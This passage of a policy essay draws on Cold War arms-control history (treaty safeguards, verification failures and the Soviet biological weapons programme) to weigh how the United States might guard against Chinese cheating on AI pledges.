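Her best example is the battleship *Bismarck*, which Germany announced at 35,000 tons, the limit Britain and Germany had accepted. The ship displaced 41,700 tons. Thomas Phillips, the British Admiralty's director of plans, had helped to negotiate the naval agreement with Germany. When questions arose about the ship, he replied that the main safeguard was "the good faith of the signatories". The Admiralty rejected its own intelligence service's estimates and did not fully accept its mistake until the Soviets shared their estimates, seventeen months after the British had sunk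 the ship. Britain was rearming at sea while it misjudged the evidence of cheating.

(Dodge's wider account of the period needs some care. She writes that Japan and Germany both exceeded the Washington limits, but Germany never joined that treaty.)

The modern argument rests on the same reluctance. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that wishful thinking about rivals delays the replacement of ageing nuclear weapons and that Washington was slow to call out Russian violations. The case for the second point is strong. American officials later said that Russia began testing a forbidden missile in 2008, but the Obama administration did not publicly accuse Moscow of breaking the 1987 treaty until July 2014. In between, it negotiated New START with Russia and won the Senate's consent to it. That gave it a motive to avoid a quarrel, although officials also needed time to establish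 that the tests broke the rules.

The case that arms control left the West with ageing weapons is weaker. The United States put off replacing its weapons mainly after the Soviet collapse, when few people in Washington saw an urgent threat. Dodge blames the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty for the loss of American warhead skills and says that the United States stopped testing after Bill Clinton signed it. Clinton signed it in September 1996, but the United States had stopped testing four years earlier, after Congress voted for a moratorium. The treaty may still have helped to keep the moratorium in place.

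Trachtenberg also cites Washington's lack of openness about China's nuclear build-up. No treaty limited Chinese nuclear forces, so officials had no agreement to protect. Governments keep quiet about rivals for many reasons, including to hide how they obtained the information.

Susan Koch, a former White House arms control official, described four cases of cheating in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), the record of a symposium. They were Germany after Versailles, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty, Iraq after the first Gulf War, and North Korea. Only the Soviet case ended well, with Moscow eventually admitting the violation and dismantling enough of the radar to disable it. Koch thinks the violator usually cared more about cheating than the others did about stopping it, which would make enforcement weak even where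 no agreement had made anyone complacent. Her cases also cannot show how often treaties weaken a government's response, because she chose only ones in which a country had cheated.

If anything, the Reagan administration was too quick to accuse the Soviet Union of cheating. It alleged seven Soviet violations in 1984, thirteen in 1985 and eighteen in 1986. A 1988 study found all but one of the allegations inaccurate, ambiguous or no longer relevant, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*. That verdict was too generous to Moscow, because Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had kept up a biological weapons programme, as Reagan's officials had charged. Reagan signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles while his officials were making these accusations, so a government can agree to arms control and still accuse the other side of cheating.

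Krepon argues that treaty opponents, after raising one false alarm after another, moved on from warning about lulling to "stifling". He says they blocked the modernisation of monitoring systems, opposed full funding for carrying out treaties and delayed the confirmation of officials who would negotiate new ones. If they succeeded, the United States would see less of what its rivals were doing, which is the result the lulling argument predicts from treaties. Krepon was a lifelong advocate of arms control, and his post gives no budget figures, so it doesn't show how much monitoring was lost. But anyone who opposes an agreement because the other side will cheat has a particular reason to fund monitoring.

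### What complacency over AI would look like

Complacency after an AI summit would show up as cutbacks that the summit helped cause. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, might lose money or staff. Officials might do less to protect American models from theft. Intelligence agencies might move analysts away from Chinese laboratories, though the public would probably not learn of this for years.

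No such cut has been publicly visible since the September summit. Washington was tightening its restrictions on advanced AI chips around the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. But less than three months is too short a test, because agencies drew up their 2027 budget requests well before September.

The months after the 2025 Busan summit are a harder case, because the United States loosened two safeguards soon after Trump and Xi Jinping had promised to work together on AI. The Commerce Department suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. That December, Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, a powerful AI processor, to China. However, neither decision depended on believing a Chinese promise about AI. Washington suspended the rule as part of a trade deal in which China suspended export controls on rare earths,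 and Trump wanted a quarter of the revenue from the chip sales.

Today's pledges also don't give senators the bargaining power that pushed up Cold War spending. Presidents bought weapons and paid for monitoring partly because they needed sceptical senators to vote for treaties, whereas Trump needs no votes for a pledge. But the pledges have not required American companies to stop any work, so keeping them does little to set the United States back.

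The Cold War record suggests watching for officials who keep quiet about violations more than for budget cuts. An American agency that discovered a Chinese breach of an AI pledge this week would have to report it to a White House that is preparing for the Miami summit and may not want to publicize the breach.

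## Safeguards written into ratification

Governments usually address the fear that an arms treaty will make them careless by committing, when they approve it, to programmes that will keep them prepared if it fails. American officials call these programmes safeguards, and the practice dates from the 1963 test ban.

### Four conditions in 1963

America's military chiefs had mixed feelings about the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from August 1963, gives their reasons. If both sides kept the treaty, they thought, the United States could not overtake the Soviet Union in very large warheads, while Soviet scientists could probably close the American lead in small ones by testing underground. They supported the treaty anyway, because it might divide Moscow from Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. But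 their support depended on four safeguards:

1. An aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests.
2. Modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists.
3. The facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty.
4. Better equipment for detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

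The Chiefs judged that anything the Soviet Union learned from secret tests would matter little to the military balance if the United States kept up the safeguards. But they worried that Moscow might abruptly abandon the treaty and begin a large series of atmospheric tests. Moscow had done something similar in September 1961, when it ended a testing pause of almost three years. The United States resumed underground tests that month but did not test in the atmosphere until the following April. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) attributes part of that delay to Kennedy's own choice.

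The Senate's party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, also asked the president for a written statement. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, gave them "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". He promised money and staff for underground testing, strong laboratories and better detection, and said the United States would stay ready to resume atmospheric testing. The letter helped win over Dirksen, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, according to Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a study for Congress.

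On the day of the vote, California congressman Hosmer complained to Kennedy that nobody had worked out what these assurances would require. In *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty Costly but Vital*, Hosmer (1963) estimated their cost at about $1 billion in capital spending and $250 million a year after that. He also reminded Kennedy of the president's own 1962 warning that first-rate scientists would not stay to prepare for tests that might never happen.

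The warning proved accurate about the readiness to test in the atmosphere. Maintaining it was expensive, and underground tests supplied much of the knowledge weapons designers needed. In January 1976 President Gerald Ford reduced the commitment from prompt resumption to a "basic capability". In 1993 Congress banned spending on it.

The Chiefs had been reporting regularly on all four safeguards. Their fifteenth report, covering July 1975 to September 1976, rated the readiness to test as adequate but the underground programme and the laboratories as only marginally adequate, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). Readiness may have been rated adequate because Ford had just lowered the standard.

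The underground programme conducted more than 700 tests and continued until 1992. By 1971 a Pentagon official, Carl Walske, was crediting it with making the new Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles far more effective. The programme had powerful supporters because it gave the laboratories work and the armed services weapons they wanted. The capability to resume atmospheric tests had few such supporters because maintaining it mainly meant waiting.

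### New weapons after SALT I

In 1972 both Congress and the Pentagon attached conditions to the first SALT agreements. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told lawmakers that he could not support the agreements unless Congress funded new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. The Joint Chiefs asked for good intelligence, modernisation and vigorous research.

Senator Henry Jackson objected that the interim agreement let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States. Because the agreement was not a treaty, both houses of Congress approved it by joint resolution, to which Jackson proposed an amendment. The Senate adopted his amendment by 56 votes to 35. It asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union, and declared that the success of the agreements depended on a vigorous programme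 of research and modernisation.

Jackson got most of what he wanted. In 1974 Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings for the next treaty. The United States spent the decade developing the Trident submarine, the B-1, the MX missile and an air-launched cruise missile (Miller 1984, *Politics over Promise*). Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1 in 1977, but Ronald Reagan revived it four years later. The interim agreement expired in 1977, but the Trident submarines that followed it are still in service.

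### A safeguard without its treaty

In 1990 the Senate approved two treaties that capped the size of underground explosions and attached an updated version of the 1963 list of safeguards, again promising continued underground tests. Two years later, with the Cold War over, Congress halted testing.

Bill Clinton then made his support for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, a permanent ban on all nuclear explosions, conditional on six safeguards. The main one was stockpile stewardship, a scientific programme for checking that old warheads still work without test explosions. Clinton also promised to maintain the laboratories, the basic ability to resume testing, research on monitoring, and intelligence on other countries' nuclear programmes. Under the sixth safeguard, he would be ready to leave the treaty if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer vouch for a critical type of warhead.

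In 1999 Senate Democrats proposed an amendment making President Clinton's safeguards binding conditions of ratification. Joseph Biden, then a senator, explained that the safeguards were only statements of policy, which a later president could ignore. General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that the Chiefs supported the treaty "with the safeguards package". The Senate accepted the amendment unanimously, then rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

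The conditions therefore never took effect, but Congress kept funding stockpile stewardship. Medalia counts $68.9 billion for the programme between the 1996 and 2008 budget years, slightly more than presidents had requested. Congress had created the programme in 1993, before the treaty existed, so the treaty was not the only reason for the funding.

It is harder to say whether the United States kept its other promises. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained of a "serious brain drain" among weapons designers. A network of earthquake sensors that helps detect nuclear tests relied partly on an instrument that had been out of production for ten years. Supporters of the treaty pointed to new supercomputers and to yearly official assessments that the warheads were reliable. Medalia attributes the disagreement to vague safeguards, which left no agreed way to measure progress.

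### New START and the ten-year plan

The Senate's 2010 debate over New START was largely about money for the weapons that would remain. Jon Kyl, a senior Republican from Arizona, pressed for more spending on the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads. In 2008, before the treaty existed, he and two other senators had written to George W. Bush asking for action on the decline of the nuclear deterrent.

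By November the Obama administration was offering about $85 billion for warhead work over ten years, as well as new submarines, missiles and bombers. The Senate approved the treaty in December by 71 votes to 26, with Kyl voting against. Its resolution was also more specific than earlier safeguards. If Congress provided less money than the plan required, the president had to explain within 60 days how he would make up the shortfall and whether the United States should stay in the treaty.

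Funding fell short almost at once, when Congress gave the warhead programme less than Obama requested for the 2012 budget year. Early in 2012 he postponed a large plutonium laboratory at Los Alamos. The United States stayed in New START. Spending later recovered, reaching $8.8 billion in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016). The treaty expired in February 2026, but the new submarines, missiles and bombers are still under development or in production.

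### What safeguards do to an agreement

The physicist Leo Szilard argued in 1963 that vigorous underground testing would defeat the purpose of the test ban. Kimball and Boese (2003) lend his complaint some support in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. They write that the treaty merely drove weapons development underground, and that the Joint Chiefs made continued underground work a condition of their support. They add that ending the visible explosions also reduced public pressure for a complete ban.

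Still, the treaty did stop American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, which had spread radioactive fallout around the world. Without the safeguards, Kennedy would probably have struggled to achieve even that, because the Chiefs' opposition could have blocked ratification. How much such safeguards weaken an agreement depends on its purpose. Continued underground testing didn't undermine the treaty as a way to reduce fallout, but it meant the treaty did very little to slow the development of new warheads.

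The military can also demand concessions before anyone signs a treaty. Miller thinks Nixon and Kissinger did not pursue a ban on missiles with several warheads partly because they feared what the Pentagon would want in return. Kissinger blamed the Soviets for the lack of serious discussion.

Using safeguards to win votes has a mixed record. Medalia describes the problem as winning the 67th senator without conceding so much that the treaty's existing supporters abandon it. Safeguards won over Dirksen. In 1999 Jesse Helms, a leading opponent of the test ban, said he had no problem with the safeguards but voted against the treaty anyway. Kyl got much of the money he wanted for the nuclear laboratories without giving his vote in return. A safeguard can therefore be sound policy and still fail to persuade the senator who asked for it.

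A safeguard may also look to the rival like preparation to cheat. An American crew keeping a Pacific test site ready in case Moscow broke the treaty would have looked much like one preparing for Washington to break it. Kennedy reduced the ambiguity by publishing his letter, which said what the United States was keeping ready and why. There is little sign that Moscow treated the safeguards as evidence of bad faith, perhaps because it had a large underground programme too. But China and France, according to Burr and Montford, saw the treaty as superpower hypocrisy and refused to sign.

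### Safeguards for an AI pledge

A president doesn't need Senate votes to make an AI pledge, but could promise in a public letter to stay prepared, as Kennedy did. Biden's objection to Clinton's safeguards would also apply to such a letter. Ordinary legislation would last longer. Stockpile stewardship began as a section of the annual defence bill, and Congress could put AI safeguards in the same bill without voting on the pledge.

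In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations for coping with AI systems that automate AI research. Several would also work as safeguards for a pledge to China, including three of the obvious ones, though the institute did not design them for that purpose.

The first safeguard is testing. The institute wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, about one per cent of what the country spent on maintaining nuclear warheads in 2016. If the centre tested Chinese models as well as American ones, officials could regularly measure the American lead and would be more likely to notice if a pledge was eroding it.

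Another safeguard is protecting model weights, the trained parameters that make up an AI model, from theft. The institute wants government agencies to agree on security guidelines and test them in a government facility. The 1963 list included nothing like this, but theft matters more in AI because a country that stole a finished model could skip much of the work of building it. Good security would also alarm Beijing less than most safeguards, since it does not prepare the United States to break any promise.

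The institute's recommendations on intelligence closely follow the 1963 list. It recommends that American agencies collect and analyse more information on foreign AI development, and find ways to monitor large concentrations of computing power without the other country's help. It also wants to use the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A government could do both, as Washington did when it pursued arms talks while improving its satellites.

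None of the 23 recommendations covers maintaining the ability to resume work that a pledge had stopped. The case for doing so is an inference from the 1963 safeguards. If both countries promised to keep people in charge of designing new AI systems, for example, such a safeguard would require American companies to keep the staff, chips and plans to restart the forbidden work in case China cheated. That would shorten their response time, meaning how long they would need to recover after the cheating was discovered.

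Atmospheric testing suggests that this ability to resume would be the first to decay, but it should be easier to maintain in AI. Chips and engineers can do permitted work while they wait, whereas a Pacific test site had few other uses. The institute proposes that, if automated research became too dangerous, companies should move resources from it to safety research and new uses of existing models. Many of the people and machines would then be doing work similar to what they might have to resume.

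Barry Hannah, a Navy warhead official, suggested to Medalia that the United States rehearse a nuclear test every year with a dummy device to maintain skills and identify missing equipment. AI companies could rehearse a restart in the same way, stopping before the forbidden step.

This reserve of chips and staff is also the safeguard most likely to frighten the other side, because it would allow a quick breakout. Beijing could reasonably want an equivalent reserve, and each government would then have to worry about the other's. Disclosing in advance what they were keeping ready, and what would lead them to use it, would remove some of the suspicion but would not stop either side from misusing its reserve.

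The idea of a fixed review date is also an inference, drawn from the Cold War debate over how long a nuclear test ban should last. In 1978 the Carter administration was considering a ban of three or five years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disliked both, but thought three years less risky if testing was sure to resume afterwards. They also doubted that a ban with an announced option to resume testing would do much to discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons.

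An AI pledge could avoid some of that difficulty if the date triggered a decision instead of automatically ending the pledge. Officials could, for example, report to Congress every six months on what China appeared to be doing, whether the other safeguards had been funded, and whether the pledge was still worth keeping. Medalia suggests that Congress hear dissenters alongside the officials who run each programme. That would matter even more for a pledge that a president had recently presented as a success.

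## How the Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest example for critics of unverified agreements. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in April 1972 and spent the next two decades building the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections, Soviet officials lied about the programme throughout, and Western governments could not prove what they suspected until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

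The fullest account is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history of about 900 pages by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. The Russian archives are closed, so they relied heavily on interviews, including some with about a dozen of the programme's former scientists. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they say they could not settle some of the most important questions, including why Moscow ran the programme.

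### A ban without inspections

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The Vietnam War had sharpened public criticism of American chemical and biological programmes, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had given Henry Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. Wampler (2001), who edited the declassified papers on the decision, notes that Nixon still allowed work on offensive uses where defence required it. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

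Britain, which had also given up biological weapons, proposed a treaty banning them. Until then, diplomats had always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together, and Moscow opposed separating them until 1971. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), written for a congressional hearing, Leitenberg recounts that American and Soviet negotiators then cut on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, forbids countries to develop, make or keep biological agents except for peaceful or protective purposes. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

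Washington recognised in 1972 that nobody could reliably verify the biological weapons ban, according to *SIG Meeting on CBW Arms Control* (1981), a secret State Department strategy paper. It signed because it did not want the weapons itself and because most people abhorred them. It also thought their "questionable military utility" made violations unlikely and the consequences of any violation minimal. The prediction that violations were unlikely was already wrong when Nixon's government made it.

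### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928. Leitenberg writes that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the very end of 1971, a few months before Soviet diplomats signed the convention. The expanded programme was to use genetic engineering, which Western scientists were then inventing.

Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as part of the civilian economy but took its orders from a directorate of the General Staff. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the secret order that created it to 1971. According to The Spectator (1993), a general began setting up the institutes in 1973, and they grew quickly in the middle of the decade. The Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry making medicines and dietary supplements, so another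 group of biological institutes did not look strange. In 1974 the government issued a decree promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, and Biopreparat's scientists could then explain much of their work as part of a public national effort.

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran them. Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, gives a similar figure of more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan in his memoir *Biohazard*.

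Estimates of the workforce vary more. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) puts it at tens of thousands at the programme's peak. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, gives 65,000, including support staff. All these figures are hard to check, because few people in the programme knew much beyond their own part. Zilinskas writes that it was even more secret than the nuclear programme, since nuclear weapons were legal.

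### The deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), and killed at least 68 people. Maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the army did not tell even the local health authorities what the disease was, and they might have saved more patients if they had known.

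The first report in the West appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with close links to Soviet émigrés. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov.

Washington asked Moscow for an explanation on 17 March 1980, during the convention's first review conference in Geneva. *Soviet Reply to Démarche on Sverdlovsk BW Incident* (State Department, 1980), a cable from the American embassy, contains the text of the reply, which came three days later. The Foreign Ministry blamed an "ordinary outbreak" among animals, which it said had spread to people who ate meat from cattle sold in breach of veterinary rules. It denied that there had been any quarantine and accused the Americans of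 trying to cast doubt on the convention.

The tainted-meat story lasted for more than a decade, partly because it was plausible. Anthrax occurred naturally in the region, and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. The CIA asked Meselson to review its evidence, but he was not persuaded that spores had escaped from a laboratory. When Soviet scientists brought autopsy data to the United States in 1988, he called their explanation "completely plausible", and he told a Senate hearing the following year that the evidence supported it.

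He changed his mind after the Soviet collapse, when Russia let him take a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The team reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (*Science*, 1994) that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak. Livestock had died farther along the same line.

The outbreak showed that the spores came from Compound 19, but other evidence was needed to show whether the laboratory's work broke the treaty. Meselson estimated that the release was small enough to have come from defensive research, which the convention allows. American weapons experts scoffed at his figure and thought the release was far larger.

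### Two defectors and an admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989 (Zilinskas gives the date as March). He told British officials how large Biopreparat was and what it was trying to do, and they told the Americans.

Kremlin papers published in Hoffman (2010), *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show that in January 1990 the Soviet Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information about biological weapons. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict Moscow's decade of denials that it had ever had such weapons. The Foreign Ministry dropped the proposal the next day and apologised for its "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

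The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading history of the programme. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met the American secretary of state, James Baker, with a script that read "We have no biological weapons." By Leitenberg's count, Western leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close the programme up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg says party documents prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme, although the military lied to him as well. Hoffman thinks Gorbachev's role before May 1990 is unclear.

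After long negotiations, American and British experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. In 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy chief, moved to the United States and took the name Ken Alibek. His account showed that the Reagan administration, whose accusations many scientists had doubted, had understated the programme.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In early 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union had violated the convention and that the deaths had come from a military accident. That April he banned biological weapons work by decree. He also told an interviewer that the head of the KGB had ordered the facilities scrapped after the accident, but that officials "simply moved" the laboratories elsewhere.

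Yeltsin left the programme's military leaders in their jobs, and by September Washington and London had concluded that the work was continuing. They got Russia to sign a Trilateral Statement promising access to the Defence Ministry's biological sites. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996, despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton.

Western governments had more success where they had something to offer. American and European aid to convert Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites to civilian work also let outsiders see what was happening there. The three main military laboratories stayed closed, and after Vladimir Putin came to power Russia went back to claiming that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

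### Why Moscow cheated

The simplest explanation for the cheating is that the programme already existed and had powerful supporters. In the late 1960s Yefim Smirnov, the general who had run it since the 1950s, faced critics inside the Defence Ministry who called it ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with so many nuclear weapons. Nixon ended the American programme for similar reasons, but the Soviet critics lost the argument.

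Zilinskas gives much of the credit for that to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to help it catch up. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had little personal interest in weapons but knew how to win support for them. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure Ovchinnikov said this but thinks it describes how the money was won.

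The generals had their own reasons for wanting biological weapons. They thought the United States was ahead in strategic weapons, and Soviet troops had fought Chinese troops on the border in 1969. A secret weapon could also surprise enemies who had not prepared for it. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including the high probability of keeping the programme secret. The lack of inspections let Moscow sign a ban on the weapons with little risk, though it probably was not why Moscow wanted them.

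Soviet officials also claimed to believe that the Americans were cheating. Every former scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked about it remembered KGB briefings on a continuing American programme. The United States had supposedly closed its military laboratories and passed the work to universities and private companies. A Soviet delegation that toured the former American weapons facilities in August 1972 complained that the visit was superficial. A speculative article about future biological weapons in a US Army journal may have seemed more sinister to Soviet officials than it was, because such an article in a Soviet journal would almost always have signalled official approval.

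Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended. But lower-ranking officers may well have believed the briefings. Soviet military intelligence also often exaggerated foreign threats to get money for new weapons.

American intelligence made it easier for Moscow to believe that the United States had kept a hidden biological programme after 1969. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how the United States fed Moscow false reports of such a programme through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the Americans. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, pointed out that the Soviet leadership stepped up its own work soon afterwards. The FBI and the Army had been running deceptions about chemical and biological weapons since 1965. Leitenberg writes that the White House's National Security Council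 learned only in early 1971 that they were still telling Moscow about an offensive programme that Nixon had closed, and that the deception ended by the middle of that year.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" and suggest in their book that it may have led the Soviet Union to expand its work on anthrax. But in 2014 Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Former officials had told him so, and the party documents he had seen never mentioned it. Soviet intelligence also never found a site for the supposed American work.

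The documents are weak evidence, because they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. But Leitenberg is probably right, because a programme that had survived since 1928, and that a general and a prominent scientist were promoting, did not need false American reports to keep going. The reports would have been most useful to Smirnov and his allies in arguments with sceptical colleagues, who could not check them.

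Moscow could point to one true American breach. The CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in defiance of Nixon's order, which a Senate investigation revealed in 1975. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. They came too late to explain the 1971 decision, but they would have made it harder for anyone in Moscow to argue for stopping.

### Whether the West relaxed

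American agencies had suspected Compound 19 for years before the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and in March 1980 they wrote that the site had "long been suspected" of weapons research, according to the State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. But they did not think seriously about production until the outbreak. The R Street Institute, in its warning about AI agreements, therefore overstates the surprise when it says the countries that kept the ban "never saw the defection coming."

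Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on Soviet biological weapons as thin before 1972, "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s, and a little better in the 1980s. Since it was already thin before the treaty, the treaty can't be the main reason it was poor.

How Washington handled Sverdlovsk is the best evidence that it had grown less watchful. The United States already had the satellite images and intercepts from the spring of 1979, but analysts recognised what they might mean only after the émigré newspaper's report. Still, a few trucks and roadblocks in a closed Soviet city would not have stood out in any year.

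Suspecting the Soviet Union of cheating was easier than proving it. An undated paper from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, describes peaceful and military research on disease as "virtually indistinguishable". In 1980 the American agencies, except for the State Department, agreed that an active weapons programme at Sverdlovsk was highly probable. State Department analysts accepted that the accident had involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence of current production.

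A weak accusation of cheating can make people less likely to believe a strong one. The Reagan administration damaged its own case by also accusing the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, nicknamed "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, later found that charge unsubstantiated, which probably made him more doubtful about Sverdlovsk.

Washington also lacked a good way to respond. By October 1981 it had protested six times without getting a satisfactory answer, according to *CBW Issues* (1981), a State Department paper for senior officials. The treaty also allowed it to complain to the Security Council, where Moscow would use its veto, or to withdraw. Withdrawal would have freed the United States to build biological weapons again, but American officials had written a few days earlier that it was unlikely to restart its programme "under any circumstances".

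The problem extended beyond biological weapons. An early-1980s government study held in the Reagan Library concluded that even when Washington could verify a violation, "it has rarely succeeded in halting proscribed conduct."

Even after Pasechnik's defection supplied much of the missing evidence, the Bush administration kept the matter quiet. Bush did not raise it when he met Gorbachev at Malta five weeks later. The two had much else to settle, including the future of Germany, and Gorbachev was losing his grip on power. But it is hard to call American leaders complacent, because they repeatedly pressed Moscow in private from May 1990.

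The detection time, or how long the cheating went on before the other side knew, depends on what counts as knowing. Rumours from Sverdlovsk reached the West about four and a half years after the convention came into force, Pasechnik defected after fourteen and a half years, and a Russian president admitted the truth after seventeen.

### What the cheating cost

The United States lost very little by keeping the ban, because it had given up biological weapons more than two years before it signed. If it had refused to sign, it would still have had none, and the Soviet Union would probably have built the same programme, whose expansion it had already approved. R Street's conclusion that the cheating party gained "a distinct edge" is true only of biological weapons, and the treaty did not create that edge.

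America's nuclear weapons also limited what the Soviet Union could do with its secret biological arsenal. Moscow could not use the arsenal to deter anyone without admitting that it existed, so it would have been useful only in a war. Leitenberg found no evidence of the long-range missile warheads that other writers have reported, and says the systems the Soviet military did build could not have reached any part of the continental United States except Alaska.

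Soviet biological weapons could reach Europe and China. Zilinskas writes that NATO countries were badly prepared for a biological attack, and they could hardly prepare for weapons they did not know about. The danger therefore fell mainly on America's allies, who would have learned how badly the treaty had failed only after a war had begun. The programme's known victims at Sverdlovsk, however, were Soviet citizens.

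The treaty also had some value after it was broken. It gave Washington and London grounds to protest, and it forced Soviet leaders to hide and deny work that they could otherwise have done openly. Yeltsin promised by decree that Russia would honour the convention, but he failed to make his Defence Ministry comply.

The episode made the United States more insistent on inspections, but not consistently. In the 1980s Washington demanded them for chemical weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 includes them. But in 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring to the biological weapons ban. It doubted that the measures would catch cheats, and worried that they would put its own defensive research and American companies' business secrets at risk. In 2022 the members of the biological weapons convention set up a working group that may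 consider verification. Dando and Whitby (2024) thought rapid progress unlikely.

### How far the case applies to AI

A cover like Biopreparat's would be even easier to arrange in AI. The Soviet Union had to create an organisation that looked civilian, whereas ordinary companies already build the most advanced AI systems in both the United States and China. A forbidden project could be a team inside such a company, using the same staff and equipment as permitted work. AI research also has a dual-use problem similar to that of biology, because an experiment to test whether a model is dangerous may look much like one meant to make it dangerous.

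Each side would suspect the other, as in the 1970s. Soviet officials thought that the Americans had hidden their weapons work in universities and companies, and Moscow was hiding its own in much the same way. Chinese officials could easily think the same of American AI companies that work with the Pentagon. Judging by the Soviet visit of 1972, tours of a few laboratories would not reassure them much.

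An American agency might also be tempted to make Beijing waste money by planting stories about a secret AI project. The biological deception suggests this could go badly wrong if the United States had promised not to have such a project, especially if the White House didn't know about the stories. Before making that pledge, a president would need to find out what American intelligence was telling Beijing.

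The biological weapons ban is a poor guide to how much a country would risk by relying on an unverified AI pledge. Nixon gave up weapons that his own advisers thought were of little use, but neither Washington nor Beijing could say that about AI, which matters to their economies as well as their armed forces. A country that cheated on an AI pledge could also profit openly by selling better models without revealing how it had made them, whereas the Soviet Union had to keep Biopreparat's achievements secret.

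AI should be easier to monitor than biological weapons in one respect, because a very large data centre is hard to hide, while a biological weapons plant could pass for a medicine factory. But seeing the data centre would not reveal whether the work inside broke a promise. American agencies suspected Compound 19 for years before the accident, but they learned what it was for only from people who had worked in the programme.

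## Cheating within the letter of an agreement

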